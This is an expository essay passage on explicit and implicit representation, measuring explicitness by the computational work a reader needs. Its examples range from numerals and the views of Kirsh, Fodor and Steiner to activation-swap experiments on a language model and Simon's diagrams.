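# Explicit and implicit representation and the computational cost of recovering information

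## What it means for information to be explicit or implicit

Information is explicit in a representation when a user can get it with little or no work. It is implicit when the representation determines the answer but the user still has to compute it. Philosophers, psychologists, neuroscientists and computer scientists all rely on this distinction, though they do not all mean the same thing by it. In one simple illustration, Marr (1982) wrote the number thirty-seven as 37, 100101 and XXXVII in *The Philosophy and the Approach*, the first chapter of *Vision*.

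The Arabic numeral 37 stands for three tens and seven ones, so it makes explicit how the number breaks down into powers of ten. The binary numeral for the same number, 100101, stands for one 32, one 4 and one 1, so it makes explicit the breakdown into powers of two. Powers of ten are easy to recognise in Arabic numerals because each is a 1 followed by zeros, as in 1000. In binary, 1000 is written 1111101000, which has no obvious pattern. Powers of two are easy to recognise in binary, where 4096 is a 1 followed by twelve zeros. A reader given the Arabic numeral 4096 can check that it is a power of two by halving it until reaching 1, which takes twelve steps.

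XXXVII has no columns and doesn't fully set out the number's breakdown into powers of ten or powers of two. The reader has to add up three tens, a five and two ones. The tens are easier to read off than the powers of two, since X is itself a power of ten, but Marr's own complaint about Roman numerals concerned arithmetic, especially multiplication. A person can multiply 37 by ten by writing a zero at the end, but multiplying XXXVII by ten means replacing every letter to get CCCLXX. Marr concluded that any way of writing information down makes some of it explicit at the expense of the rest, which may become "quite hard to recover".

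How easily information can be recovered also depends on who or what is recovering it. Electronic circuits suit base 2, but people want base 10. A calculating machine can therefore be designed to convert its input to binary, compute, and convert the result back, or to work in decimal throughout on less efficient circuits. Marr reported that general-purpose computers mostly converted to binary, while pocket calculators worked in decimal.

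A *representation* is a state or structure that carries information about something and that some system can use, such as a string of digits on paper. (Marr used the word for the whole numeral system with its rules, and called the string a description.) The *reader* is whatever extracts the information: a person, a program, or one part of a network. The *recovery cost* is the number of steps or the amount of memory, network layers or training examples the reader needs to extract it. Information is *explicit* for a reader when this cost is at or near zero, and *implicit* when the representation determines the answer but the reader has to compute further to get it. Both terms are matters of degree and depend on the reader. For example, a person who has memorised the powers of two immediately recognises 4096 as one of them, while someone who hasn't may need to work it out. David Kirsh, a cognitive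 scientist, later proposed measuring explicitness by the amount of work required.

### What mutual information leaves out

The standard measure of information is blind to these differences in cost. Mutual information, which comes from Claude Shannon's mathematical theory of communication, is the amount by which knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another:

I(X; Y) = H(X) − H(X | Y)

Here H(X) is the uncertainty about X before Y is known, and H(X | Y) is the average uncertainty that remains afterward. Both are measured in bits, where one bit is the uncertainty in a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely.

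Suppose somebody picks a number from 1 to 64 at random. The uncertainty is six bits, and seeing the number written down removes all six, whichever numeral system the writer used. Whether the number is a power of two is less uncertain. Only seven of the sixty-four numbers are, so "no" is a good guess from the start and the uncertainty is about half a bit. Seeing the number in any of the three numeral systems removes all of that too. The binary and Roman numerals therefore have the same mutual information with the answer, although a reader can see the answer at a glance in binary and needs some arithmetic to get it from the Roman numeral. Mutual information depends only on how strongly two variables are statistically related, which amounts to assuming a reader with unlimited computation.

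Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026), in *Use and usability*, reviewed how philosophers, neuroscientists and computer scientists use the word "representation". In the loosest usage, any internal state that depends statistically on something represents it, so a person's heart rate represents how excited they are. Stricter usages require that the information serve the system's goals or be in a format the system can use, and the strictest require that the system actually use it. Baker and colleagues do not rank these usages, since they suit different research projects. The definition adopted above requires that a system be able to use the information, but not that it does so.

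An encrypted file could be said to represent its original contents only for someone who has the key and the means to decrypt it. An eavesdropper without the key lacks information as well as computing power, so the example is not purely about computational cost, but it does show that whether a format is usable depends on who is using it. Newer measures of *usable information* account for this by limiting the reader to a stated set of methods.

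### Open to report, or ready for use

In psychology, however, "explicit" has usually meant "conscious". In Daniel Schacter's influential definition, a person shows explicit memory when a task requires conscious recollection of an earlier experience, and implicit memory when the earlier experience improves performance on a task that does not require conscious recollection. Arthur Reber similarly defined implicit learning as learning that happens largely without conscious attempts to learn.

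Dienes and Perner (1998), in *A theory of implicit and explicit knowledge*, asked why psychologists who mean "conscious memory" do not call it that. Their alternative starts from ordinary speech, in which a person who calls someone a bachelor conveys that he is unmarried without stating it. On their account, a fact is explicit if the system has an internal state whose function is to indicate that fact. This requires that the system could also have been in a different state, either for the fact being false or for taking no view on it. Anything else that must be true for the state to mean what it does is implicit.

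This puts conscious knowledge at the far end of a scale of explicitness. A system that registers a cat may explicitly represent only the property of being a cat. It may also represent the particular animal, that the animal has this property, and that this is true now. It may even represent that it knows this. Dienes and Perner adopt a theory on which a conscious state is one that its owner can have a further thought about. On that theory, conscious knowledge requires all of these representations, or at least the ability to form them. A system can represent much of this explicitly without any consciousness.

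Dienes and Perner apply the scheme to an illusion that Bruce Bridgeman studied. Observers looked at a stationary dot inside a rectangular frame. When the frame moved, the dot seemed to move the opposite way. The display then vanished, and the observers had to indicate which of five marked places the dot had been in. When they answered in words, the illusion shifted every observer's answer. When they pointed, about half were quite accurate. Dienes and Perner reasoned that pointing is partly a movement and partly a statement, and predicted that observers told to touch the dot would escape the illusion altogether. Bridgeman ran that version and told them that they did (a private communication, so it deserves less weight than the published results). When observers pointed after an eight-second delay, the illusion shifted all their responses.

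The dot's true position was therefore available, for a few seconds, in a form that the system guiding the hand could use immediately. The observers could not report it because they consciously saw the dot in the wrong position. The information was explicit for the system guiding the hand but out of reach for the system that produces speech.

Blindsight gives a similar result. People with this condition, which follows brain damage, report seeing nothing in part of their visual field, yet respond to what is there. Anthony Marcel found that one patient, G.Y., detected a change in illumination better by blinking than by saying yes or no, and better when invited to guess than when asked for a firm judgement. Guessing produced more hits and fewer false alarms, so G.Y. was not just more willing to say yes.

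Verbal reports can also mislead in the opposite direction, by including information that was not explicit. Someone given a minute with the numeral 4096 may correctly say that it is a power of two, but they had to work this out because the numeral does not make it explicit. An untimed test of what people can say therefore mixes information that was ready for use with information they computed before answering.

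Recovery cost concerns how ready information is for use. From here on, "explicit" has that sense and implies nothing about consciousness. Dienes and Perner would not fully accept this usage, because they treat accessibility and explicitness as separate dimensions. They also object that calling knowledge inaccessible is imprecise until someone specifies in what way. For a fluent speaker, getting from "bachelor" to "unmarried" takes almost no computation, so the information is close to explicit on a view based on recovery cost, but for Dienes and Perner it stays implicit however fast the step is. Specifying the reader and measuring the recovery cost for that reader is a fair answer to their objection about imprecision.

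### Weights, activations and the forward pass

Artificial neural networks make that counting unusually concrete, because researchers can inspect every number in them. A trained network holds information in its *weights*, which are numbers it learns in training and keeps afterwards, and in its *activations*, which are temporary numbers it recomputes for each input. It computes in a series of *layers*. Each layer uses its weights to combine the activations it receives, applies a simple nonlinear operation, such as setting negative totals to zero, and passes the result on. One run of an input through all the layers is a *forward pass*. The number of layers does not depend on how hard the question is, so a forward pass is a fixed amount of computation and cannot do anything that takes more steps than the layers provide.

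A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and keeps a list of activations for each position in the text. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, a paper from the AI company Anthropic, describes how this list changes from layer to layer. At the first layer, it encodes little more than which token is at that position. Every layer then reads from it and writes to it. After the last layer, a single multiplication by a fixed table of numbers turns the list into a score for each token in the vocabulary, and the model uses these scores to predict the next token.

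That final multiplication consists of weighted sums. A weighted sum multiplies each activation by a chosen number and adds up the results. It is about the least computation that can extract information from activations, since a network's own layers do the same thing at every stage. Suppose the six digits of 100101 are six activations. With the multipliers 32, 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1, the weighted sum gives the value, 37. With all six multipliers set to 1, it counts the ones, and a positive number is a power of two exactly when that count is one. Applying a cut-off to a weighted sum of decimal digits cannot identify powers of two. The numbers 2, 3 and 4 differ only in their last digit, so the sum for 3 is always halfway between the sums for 2 and 4, or equal to both, and no cut-off can separate 3 from the other two. The decimal digits still contain the information, but extracting it takes more than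 a weighted sum.

Baker and colleagues note that neuroscientists often call information "explicit" if one further plausible stage of neural processing could extract it. To test what a representation contains, researchers build a decoder, which under this definition can usually compute only a weighted sum. This restriction is a rough approximation of a neural stage. It is too strict because single neurons can do more than add, and too lenient because real neurons connect to only some of the others. A decoder's success also doesn't show that the system itself uses the information.

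Researchers can test whether a model uses a piece of information by changing the activations that represent it and observing the output. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) reports such experiments on the company's model Claude. For each word in the vocabulary, the researchers found the pattern of activations that makes Claude more likely to say that word at some later point. They then gave Claude a sentence to complete about the number of legs on the animal that spins webs. The word "spider" appears in neither the question nor the answer, but its pattern appeared partway through the layers. When the researchers replaced it with the pattern for "ant", the answer changed from 8 to 6. The prompt implicitly determined which animal was meant, and the earlier layers computed an explicit representation of it that the later layers used.

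Another of these experiments gave a result similar to Bridgeman's dot. Claude read a passage in Spanish, and the researchers replaced the pattern for "Spanish" with the one for "French". When asked to name the language, Claude answered French, and when asked for a famous author who wrote in it, Claude named Victor Hugo instead of García Márquez. But when asked to continue the passage, it wrote fluent Spanish. Some other part of the activations evidently still carried the language in a form Claude could use to write it but not to name it. These are a developer's results on its own model, and the research paper calls the method imperfect, partly because it finds only concepts that match a single token. Even so, the swap shows that different processes inside one network can have different access to the same piece of information.

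Explicitness depends on how much computation it takes to recover the information, but this leaves open which resources count, for whom, and whether information that takes too much computation to recover is represented at all. The retina illustrates the last question. Its signals carry information about which object a person is looking at, but the brain has to process them much further before a weighted sum could extract it. Since an ordinary brain can do this processing, Baker and colleagues allow that one could say the retina represents the object's identity for its owner, though not for an outsider with limited computing power. One could also say that the retina supplies only the raw material, and that the brain first represents the object at some later stage.

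## Measuring explicitness by the work a reader must do

According to Kirsh, the less computation a creature must perform to extract a piece of information from a representation, the more explicitly the representation encodes that information for that creature. In *When is Information Explicitly Represented?*, Kirsh (1990) described computation itself as the process of making implicit information explicit. In his example, someone who works out that the cube root of 125 is 5 begins with a description that is not explicitly about 5 and ends with one that is.

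Kirsh later compared the numeral "5" with two longer descriptions of the same number: the fifth root of 3125 and the 17th root of 762,939,453,125. With the numeral, a reader only has to recognise a digit. To find the fifth root, a reader could try 2, 3, 4 and 5 in turn, raising each to the fifth power and comparing the result with 3125. Each attempt takes four multiplications, so the search takes sixteen. With the same method, each attempt at the 17th root takes sixteen multiplications, so the search takes sixty-four, many on much longer numbers. The number 5 is therefore explicit in the numeral, implicit in the fifth root and more deeply implicit in the 17th root.

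These counts depend on the reader's method. A reader who knows how to square repeatedly can reach a fifth power in three multiplications (x², x⁴, x⁵) and a 17th power in five (x², x⁴, x⁸, x¹⁶, x¹⁷). The totals then fall to twelve and twenty, so the 17th root still takes more work, but the gap is much smaller. C can't use a shortcut it doesn't know, so the computation that C "must" perform is best understood as the least work C can manage with the methods it has.

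Memory changes the amount of work even more. Kirsh imagined a reader who has memorised the powers of 5 up to the seventeenth. This reader can find the 17th root in one act of recall, so the 5 is close to explicit, although the expression on the page is the same. Practice similarly lets wine tasters and musicians immediately recognise things that a beginner has to puzzle out. The work also depends on how a creature processes information. Human vision handles a great deal in parallel, so a person may see at once in a picture what they would have to work out from a description.

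Putting information into words doesn't necessarily make it explicit. Kirsh's example was the grammatical English sentence "Police police police police police." Anyone who reads English knows every word, but most people can't readily extract the meaning. The sentence has the same structure as "Mice cats chase eat cheese." The first noun is the subject, the next two words describe it, and the last two are the main verb and its object. The police sentence means that police whom police keep in check also keep police in check. The words also fit the structure of "Cats chase mice dogs hate", so the reader has to find two analyses and choose between them.

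Kirsh also argued that explicit knowledge doesn't have to be in words. Someone who hears a noise may be able to show where it came from only by pointing. Kirsh thought nobody would doubt that this person explicitly knows the noise's location.

### From words on a page to constant time

People tend to think of written words when they think of explicit information. Steiner (2005), in *Mental Explicitness*, reports that Kirsh traced this intuition to four properties of words. A word has a definite location, where a reader can see it. It keeps its meaning when a writer moves it to another sentence, unless it is a word such as "here" or "I". Its meaning is definite. Anyone who knows the language can understand that meaning without interpretation or translation.

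A representation can have some of these properties without the others. The phrase "the fifth root of 3125" has a location, can be moved, and definitely refers to 5, but a reader can't get the 5 from it immediately. A neural network can have the opposite combination. Many pieces of knowledge share the same weights, so no piece has its own location, and nobody could move one elsewhere with its meaning intact. The network may still produce the right answer immediately.

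Kirsh concluded that explicitness is about "how quickly information can be accessed", and he replaced the four properties with conditions on how a system processes its symbols. In Steiner's summary, the system must be able to separate the symbols from one another easily, and identifying each symbol and its meaning must be trivial. Reading a symbol must take constant time, and the symbol must fit within the attention span of whatever operates on it. The information that a symbol explicitly encodes then depends on which processes it activates in constant time. Kirsh kept some structure, since the symbols still have to be separable, but he gave priority to availability.

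An operation takes constant time if it takes no longer on a large input than on a small one. If a reader can go straight to the last digit of a decimal numeral, checking whether the number is even takes constant time, because the other digits don't matter. Checking whether it is divisible by three usually means adding up all the digits, which takes about twice as long for a numeral with twice as many. By Kirsh's criterion, a decimal numeral makes explicit whether the number is even but, for a reader who adds up the digits, leaves implicit whether it is divisible by three.

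### Why constant time needs a budget

The criterion is too strict in some cases. In Marr's example, the number 4096 is written in binary as a 1 followed by twelve zeros. A reader who goes digit by digit must check each of the twelve zeros, and a larger power of two requires more checks. Under the criterion, the binary numeral therefore does not make it explicit to this reader that the number is a power of two. A reader who takes in the whole row at a glance avoids the problem, but only for rows up to some length.

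In a related complaint, Robert Hadley argued in 1995 that the constant-time criterion rules out virtually all sentences of natural language as explicit representations. Longer sentences take longer to read, which would explain this result. Excluding so many sentences makes the criterion hard to accept as a definition of "explicit".

In other cases the criterion is far too lenient. For any finite set of questions, a designer could in principle store every answer in a lookup table, and the system could go directly to each one within some fixed time. Even without a table, if a program eventually answers every question in the set, the time it takes on the slowest one is a fixed limit for all of them.

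If information counts as explicit whenever it can be recovered in constant time, then the best move is explicit in every position on an ordinary chessboard, including positions that grandmasters get wrong. There are finitely many positions, so a program could find the best move from any of them within some fixed number of steps, however enormous. People and machines only ever deal with finitely many cases, so this formal criterion excludes nothing that they could eventually compute.

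A stated number of steps solves both problems. Let c(R, I, C) be the smallest number of basic steps in which C can extract I from R. Then

I is explicit in R for C, within a budget of k steps, when c(R, I, C) ≤ k.

Suppose the limit is twelve multiplications. A reader who knows about repeated squaring can find the fifth root of 3125 within it, but not the 17th root, which takes twenty. A reader who multiplies step by step exceeds the limit on both. A reader who has memorised the powers of 5 needs no multiplications, although a complete account would also count the memory used. Similarly, a fluent reader can understand most ordinary sentences within a limit of a few seconds, but not the one about police. Hadley's complaint is therefore an objection to requiring constant time, but not to measuring explicitness by the work a reader must do.

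The drawback is that somebody has to choose the budget and the unit. Sometimes the task settles both. A driver has to register a red light in time to brake, so information that takes ten seconds to extract is no use. In other cases the choice depends on a theory about the reader.

In *Clarifying the conceptual dimensions of representation in neuroscience*, Pohl, Walker and colleagues (2026) distinguish two purposes a neural decoder can serve. If researchers want to know how much a neural response reveals about something, a complex decoder is often better, provided they guard against overfitting. A decoder that is too simple misses some of the information, so its score is only a lower limit on how much the response contains. If researchers want to model how the brain itself reads the response, they often restrict the decoder to weighted sums, which limits it to one stage of processing.

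Vision shows why the two purposes call for different decoders. As Pohl and colleagues note, a sophisticated decoder can extract an object's category from early visual areas, and later stages cannot add information about the object. But neural responses in the inferotemporal cortex, a later visual area, depend much more on category and much less on details such as orientation, which makes the category easier to extract.

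A budget of this kind marks the explicit end of the scale. Kirsh's 2003 encyclopedia article also considers the other end. In the abstract, Kirsh relates the degree of explicitness to the computational cost of recovering or using the information, and writes that implicit knowledge "need not be represented at all" if recovering it takes too much computation. "Using" is broader than "recovering" because a system may need to process information further before acting on it.

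### Ease of use and variety of use

A single measure of the work needed to recover information can hide differences in how the information can be used. Some people can remember a telephone number only with the phone in their hand, or the combination to a lock only while turning the dial. They recall it quickly in that situation, but they can't say it aloud or write it down for someone else. A number in a notebook in the next room takes longer to get, but its owner can dial it, dictate it, or compare it with another number.

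In a 1992 paper that Steiner discusses, the philosopher Andy Clark replaced the single scale from implicit to explicit with two dimensions: how easily a system can use the information, and how many different ways it can use it. A number that someone can enter by hand but cannot recite scores high on ease and low on variety. The philosopher Hugh Clapin similarly held that explicitness depends on the information being available to various processes in the system.

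Kirsh's measure can accommodate this if it applies to individual processes as well as to whole creatures, with each process needing its own amount of computation to extract the information. Variety of use is then the number of processes that can extract the information within a given limit on computation. In Bridgeman's experiment with the moving frame, the system guiding the hand could easily recover the dot's true position but the system producing speech could not, a difference that a single figure for the whole observer would have hidden.

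Clark's second dimension concerns what a system could do with information rather than what it does. Pohl and colleagues call a neural response functional when the brain uses the information it carries. A response may carry information about a stimulus, and even predict the animal's behaviour, only because the stimulus affects both the response and the behaviour. Experimenters can avoid this problem by changing the response directly, as Anthropic's researchers did with Claude's activations. Salzman and colleagues electrically stimulated neurons that respond most strongly to a certain direction of motion, and the subjects' reports shifted towards that direction.

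### Explicit by form

Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn defined explicitness by properties of the symbol, regardless of the reader's speed. Both were leading advocates of the classical computational theory of mind, which holds that thinking consists of operations on symbols, much as in a digital computer. Fodor held that a mental representation explicitly encodes something when it does so through its "syntactical" features, meaning features intrinsic to the symbol. Pylyshyn held that a system explicitly encodes rules when its physical states map onto the rules as written in some standard notation.

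One argument for this view is about causes. A pocket calculator responds to an electrical pattern that stands for seven, not to the number itself, and its designers arranged the circuits so that operations on these patterns give correct sums. Likewise, if a thought causes an action because of what the thought is about, something with the right form must be present to cause it. Fodor's slogan was "No intentional causation without explicit representation", where an "intentional" state is one that is about something.

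The view also explains how thoughts combine. Anyone who can think that John loves Mary can also think that Mary loves John. Fodor and Pylyshyn explained this by supposing that thoughts are built from separate symbols that stay the same when the mind rearranges them. Kirsh's emphasis on speed of access makes such symbols less important.

Another advantage of Fodor's view is that what counts as explicit doesn't change when the reader gets faster. Someone who memorises the powers of 5 adds symbols to their own memory but doesn't change the expression on the page. By Kirsh's measure, the expression must have become more explicit for that person. A researcher who wants an inventory of what a system contains may reasonably prefer Fodor's description. On both views, however, "the fifth root of 3125" doesn't make 5 explicit, since no part of the phrase is a symbol for 5.

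Steiner doubts that brains contain symbols of the kind Fodor needs. Neuroscientists have not found single neurons, or stable groups of neurons, that each stand for only one thing. The same neuron takes part in many patterns of activity. A defender of the classical theory can reply that this concerns only how the brain physically implements its symbols, as a computer might spread one file across a disk. Steiner thinks this reply assumes what it needs to prove, because whether information is explicit depends partly on how it is physically stored.

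Neural networks pose a different difficulty for Fodor's slogan. Their weights influence every step from one pattern of activity to the next, and they carry general knowledge that is not explicit in any current pattern. Steiner concludes that content can affect thinking without being explicit in Fodor's sense, though he doubts that a thought could have its effects if no explicit representation were involved.

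Fodor allowed that a symbol's syntax could be a higher-order property of a physical state, rather than simply its physical shape. The philosopher Stephen Stich went further and argued that a brain state has its syntactic properties because of how it interacts causally with other states. If Stich is right, the two views are closer than they appear, because nobody could tell which symbol a state is without knowing how other processes respond to it. A definition based on form would then depend on readers too, though it still wouldn't measure how much work those readers have to do.

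### Why some rules cannot be explicit

Even on the classical view, a system can't have an explicit representation of every rule it follows. The argument goes back to Lewis Carroll's dialogue between Achilles and a tortoise. Suppose the tortoise accepts that every multiple of ten ends in zero and that 370 is a multiple of ten, but won't conclude that 370 ends in zero. Achilles says the conclusion follows if both statements are true. The tortoise asks him to write that down as a third statement, and accepts it too. Achilles then says the conclusion follows if all three statements are true, and the tortoise asks him to write that down as well. However many statements the tortoise accepts, none of them makes it draw the conclusion.

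The same thing would happen in a machine that needed a written rule for applying each written rule. It would need another rule for applying that one, and so on, and would never act. At some point the machine must be built to do one thing after another without consulting a rule. Steiner notes that Fodor and Pylyshyn accept this. They require explicit representations of the things a computation operates on, but allow the most basic rules to be hardwired.

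In *Inexplicit Information*, the philosopher Robert Cummins (1986) distinguished representing a rule from executing it. He imagined a chess system whose program contains the instruction to bring out the queen early in the game. The system represents the positions of the pieces and can reason from them, but it doesn't represent the instruction. It is only disposed to move its queen early, much as a rubber band is disposed to stretch when pulled. Cummins denied that the system believes early queen moves are good, even if its programmer does.

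If the chess system runs on a general-purpose computer, the instruction may well be written on a disk, but the interpreter, the program that carries out instructions one by one, is what reads it. Kirsh's measure handles this case well because it specifies the reader. The interpreter can recover the rule with little computation, while the chess system cannot recover it at all. Asking whether the rule is explicit "in the computer" doesn't specify which of the two is the reader.

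Cummins gave another example of how what a system stores changes the work it must do. A novice with a broken appliance may believe that an appliance won't start if it isn't plugged in, and has to reason from that belief to the decision to check the plug. An expert may have memorized a rule to check the plug whenever an appliance won't start. The belief and the rule concern the same fact about plugs, but only the rule makes explicit what to do. Cummins expected a system with only the belief to be slower than one with the rule, and to make different kinds of mistakes.

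### Objections to measuring access

Steiner argues that accounts like Kirsh's and Clark's mistake a system's abilities for properties of its representations. How fast someone can get at information depends on their memory, attention and skill. He thinks an account of explicit representation should be about the *vehicle*, the physical structure that carries the information.

The work of recovering information depends on who is reading, but comparing expressions for a single reader removes much of this difficulty. If the same person needs no calculation for "5" and sixteen multiplications for "the fifth root of 3125", the difference must come from the expressions, because nothing else has changed. The amount of work therefore depends partly on the expression. Comparisons between readers are less secure. If a person memorises the powers of 5, the work falls although the expression is the same,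 and someone who saw only the new figure could wrongly conclude that the expression had changed. Any use of the measure therefore has to specify the reader.

Steiner also objects that the access view excludes sealed-off parts of the mind. Some stages of visual processing appear to work on information that the rest of the mind cannot access. He thinks this information should count as explicitly represented because it has physical effects and a distinct format. But he takes the access view to require that information be both easy to use and usable in a variety of ways, and information sealed inside one module does not meet the second requirement.

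This is a fair criticism of any view that requires both, or that always takes the whole creature as the reader. It does not apply if the reader can be the next stage inside the module, because the information is then explicit for that stage, though inaccessible to the system that produces speech. Clark's two dimensions also describe the case, as long as neither is required, because the information is easy to use but has very few uses. However, Kirsh's definition refers to "a creature", so this answer requires revising it to cover parts of creatures.

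The objection about stored knowledge is harder to answer. A person who knows their telephone number has it stored all day, but it is active only while they are thinking of it. Steiner points out that information can be accessible at a given moment without being accessed then. If ease of access is all that matters, unused knowledge stored in the connections between neurons counts as explicit whenever the system could retrieve it quickly.

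Steiner is right that the work of recovery alone doesn't distinguish stored information from active information. Retrieval is work too, so the stored number takes at least one more step to use than the active one and is slightly less explicit by this measure. But if the limit on work is generous enough to cover both, the definition treats them alike. Lowering the limit until only active information qualifies would be arbitrary, and it would still fail for a system with very fast retrieval. It is better to report both whether the information is stored or active and how much work a given reader must do to use it. For a neural network, this means saying whether the reader starts from the weights or from the activations.

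Hadley also disputed Kirsh's broader claim that ordinary intuitions about "explicit" and "implicit" are confused and even inconsistent. He replied that Kirsh had not shown this, and offered definitions meant to preserve most of the strong intuitions. He wanted to keep the distinction clear enough to use in a debate then dividing cognitive science, over whether people represent beliefs and rules explicitly, as classical theorists held, or implicitly, as in neural networks.

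Kirsh's measure doesn't need ordinary usage to be inconsistent. Getting the number from "the fifth root of 3125" takes more work than getting it from "5", whatever people mean by "explicit". But the measure does change the debate Hadley wanted to protect. Two researchers could agree on every fact about how long a person takes to apply a rule and still disagree about whether the rule is explicit, because they set different limits on the work a reader may do. Some of the apparent dispute about the mind would then be about where to set that limit. Measuring access times wouldn't settle the remaining structural question of whether the mind contains separate, recombinable symbols.

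### Combining structure with cost

Steiner's own definition is that a system explicitly represents some content at a given time if and only if there is a distinct physical structure whose occurrence at that time has the function of carrying that content. The structure need not have sharp boundaries in space. Its neurons can take part in other patterns, as long as the pattern as a whole does not also carry a different content. The definition excludes knowledge stored in connection weights, because the same weights carry many contents at once.

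The definition separates stored from active information and includes sealed-off modules, so it avoids the problems Steiner raised for the access view. But it doesn't allow for degrees of explicitness. Suppose an engineer builds a machine that always writes 5 as "the 17th root of 762,939,453,125" and works out the root whenever it needs the number. In that machine, the expression has the function of carrying the number 5, so on one natural reading of Steiner's definition the machine represents 5 explicitly. A machine that uses the numeral "5" would count as equally explicit, though it does far less work to recover the number.

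Daniel Dennett's earlier definition, which Steiner quotes, comes closer to including the reader. Dennett required a physically structured object in the functionally relevant place in the system, an interpretation for its elements, and some mechanism for reading it. His definition doesn't limit how much work the mechanism has to do. Adding such a limit would combine a condition on structure with one on the work of reading.

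Martínez and Ezquerro (1998), in *Explicitness With Psychological Ground*, also look for a position between structure and process. Their three conditions keep a structural requirement but treat explicitness as a matter of degree. They complain that earlier accounts had lost touch with psychology, and support their own with research that includes Annette Karmiloff-Smith's work on child development. Karmiloff-Smith argued that children often master a task before they can use the knowledge behind it for anything else, and that their minds later re-encode this knowledge in forms other processes can use. On Clark's dimensions, such knowledge starts out easy to use for one purpose, and the variety of its uses gradually grows.

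*The information-processing perspective on representation*, a later and separate account by Manolo Martínez (a different Martínez), makes computational complexity part of the definition of representation. He argues that representations are primarily signals for transmitting information, and that they are meant to efficiently balance the resources needed to send or store the signal, the loss of accuracy, and the computational complexity of encoding and decoding. On this account, a signal that is easy to decode is not automatically better, because it may take more storage or lose more detail.

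Readers can also reduce their own work by using the world around them. Kirsh (2010), in *Thinking with external representations*, gives the example of reading that the median to the hypotenuse of a right triangle is half as long as the hypotenuse. Most people sketch the triangle because the drawing makes the claim easier to understand and believe, even though they could in principle work through it by thought alone, without new information from outside.

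Kirsh explains that people do mental work wherever it takes the least effort. He counts the effort of working in the head, working on paper, and coordinating the two. A person with a pencil is in effect a different reader from the same person without one, so we have to specify someone's tools when we claim that information is explicit for them.

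## Why sentences and diagrams with the same information differ in cost

Sketching a triangle described in a sentence adds no outside information, but it makes the sentence easier to follow. Herbert Simon introduced two terms for such cases in *On the Forms of Mental Representation* (1978). Two representations are *informationally equivalent* if a reader could construct each from the other. They are *computationally equivalent* if, in addition, the reader can extract the same information from each with about the same amount of computation. A looser definition of computational equivalence allows one to be slower by a fixed factor on every task, as when a program runs on two computers of the same design but different speeds.

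*Informational equivalence but computational differences?* (Waszek, 2023) traces the distinction to a 1970s dispute over whether people think partly in mental images. Roger Shepard and Jacqueline Metzler had shown people pairs of drawings of three-dimensional objects and asked whether one was a rotated copy of the other. The average time people took to answer yes rose in proportion to the angle between the two, as if they were turning an image in their heads at a steady speed. Stephen Kosslyn defended image-like representations, which he modelled as arrays of pixels. Zenon Pylyshyn thought more abstract descriptions could explain the results. Simon wanted to make the question testable by defining a form of representation by which operations are fast on it. Psychologists could then time people's responses to find out which forms they use.

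### The same problem in different forms

Waszek credits Simon with inventing number scrabble, a game in which two players take turns picking numbers from 1 to 9, without repeats. The first to hold three numbers that add up to 15 wins. Suppose Ann takes 2, Bob takes 5, Ann takes 8 and Bob takes 4. Bob now threatens to take 6, since 4 + 5 + 6 = 15, so Ann takes it. To find out how Ann could win on her next turn, Bob has to check each pair of her numbers. She could add 7 to her 2 and 6, or 1 to her 6 and 8, and both numbers are free. She can't complete 2 and 8, because Bob has the 5. Ann therefore has two ways to win, and Bob can block only one.

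Now arrange the numbers in a magic square:

```
2  7  6
9  5  1
4  3  8
```

Every row, column and diagonal adds up to 15, and no other three different numbers from 1 to 9 do. Number scrabble is therefore tic-tac-toe played on this square. Ann holds three corners, with empty squares between 2 and 6 and between 6 and 8, and anyone who has played tic-tac-toe will recognise the trap. They will also see that Bob needed to take a side square when Ann had two opposite corners and he had the centre. In number scrabble, that means taking an odd number, but it is hard to see that he needed one from a rule about adding up to 15.

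Players can work out the square from the rule and the rule from the square, so both contain the same information. The square saves work because people are good at seeing lines and many already know how to play tic-tac-toe.

In a 1978 example, Simon described a rectangle ABCD with AB twice as long as BC. E and F are the midpoints of AB and CD. He asked whether the line EF crosses the diagonal AC inside the rectangle.

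One way to show that the diagonal AC crosses EF is to prove it from the axioms of plane geometry. A and C lie on opposite sides of the line through E and F, so the diagonal must cross that line. The diagonal stays inside the rectangle, and EF is the only part of the line inside the rectangle, so the diagonal must cross EF. A full proof would have to justify each of these steps.

Another way is to use coordinates, with D at (0, 0), A at (0, 1), B at (2, 1) and C at (2, 0). Then EF lies on x = 1 and AC lies on y = 1 − x/2, so they meet at (1, ½), which is inside the rectangle. Someone who makes a drawing instead draws the crossing point along with the two lines, and only has to notice it. Simon judged that people would generally find the axioms hardest and the drawing easiest.

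A picture helps less with some other questions. Simon asked people to imagine the same rectangle without a figure and add a line from B to F, crossing AC at H, with J as the midpoint of BF. In these informal trials, most people correctly said that JH is shorter than HF, but fewer than half could say that HF is twice as long. In coordinates, H is at (4/3, 1/3) and J is at (3/2, 1/2). The horizontal distance is 1/3 from H to F and 1/6 from H to J, so the ratio is exactly two.

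### Search, recognition and inference

In *Why a Diagram is (Sometimes) Worth Ten Thousand Words*, Larkin and Simon (1987) built computer models to compare sentences with diagrams. They call a representation *sentential* if it is a single list of items, and *diagrammatic* if it organizes items by location in a plane, so that a reader who looks at one location gets everything there. They divide a reader's work into search, which finds the items a rule needs; recognition, which matches those items to the rule's conditions; and inference, which applies the rule and adds a new item.

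In their pulley problem, a weight hangs from a rope that runs over pulley A, and the other end of the rope helps hold up a second weight. Pulley A hangs from another rope, which runs over pulley B, under pulley C and up to the ceiling. Pulley C holds up the rest of the second weight. If the first weight is 1, both ends of its rope pull with a force of 1, so pulley A pulls on the other rope with a force of 2. That rope pulls up on each side of pulley C with a force of 2, so pulley C supports 4. The first rope supports 1, so the second weight is 1 + 4 = 5.

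The solution takes the same seven inferences from either representation, but the amount of search differs greatly. With the list, the solver searched 138 items. The first step accounted for 25 of them, because its rule applies only to a weight that hangs from a single rope, and ruling out a second rope means checking the whole list. With the diagram, everything attached to the weight is in one place, and the solver never has to consider more than two neighbouring locations. The solver may make a few false starts, but these fail immediately.

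Part of this advantage comes from how Larkin and Simon set up the comparison. Their list had no index, and an index of each rope's connections would have avoided much of the search. They also assumed that moving attention to a neighbouring location is easy and didn't count those moves in the same units as the 138 checks.

In the geometry problem, two lines cross a pair of parallel lines and intersect each other between the parallels. One of the two lines bisects the segment of the other that lies between the parallels. The task is to prove that the two triangles formed by the four lines are congruent (the same shape and size). The theorems needed for the proof are about angles and sides, but the problem is stated without mentioning angles or identifying the triangles' sides.

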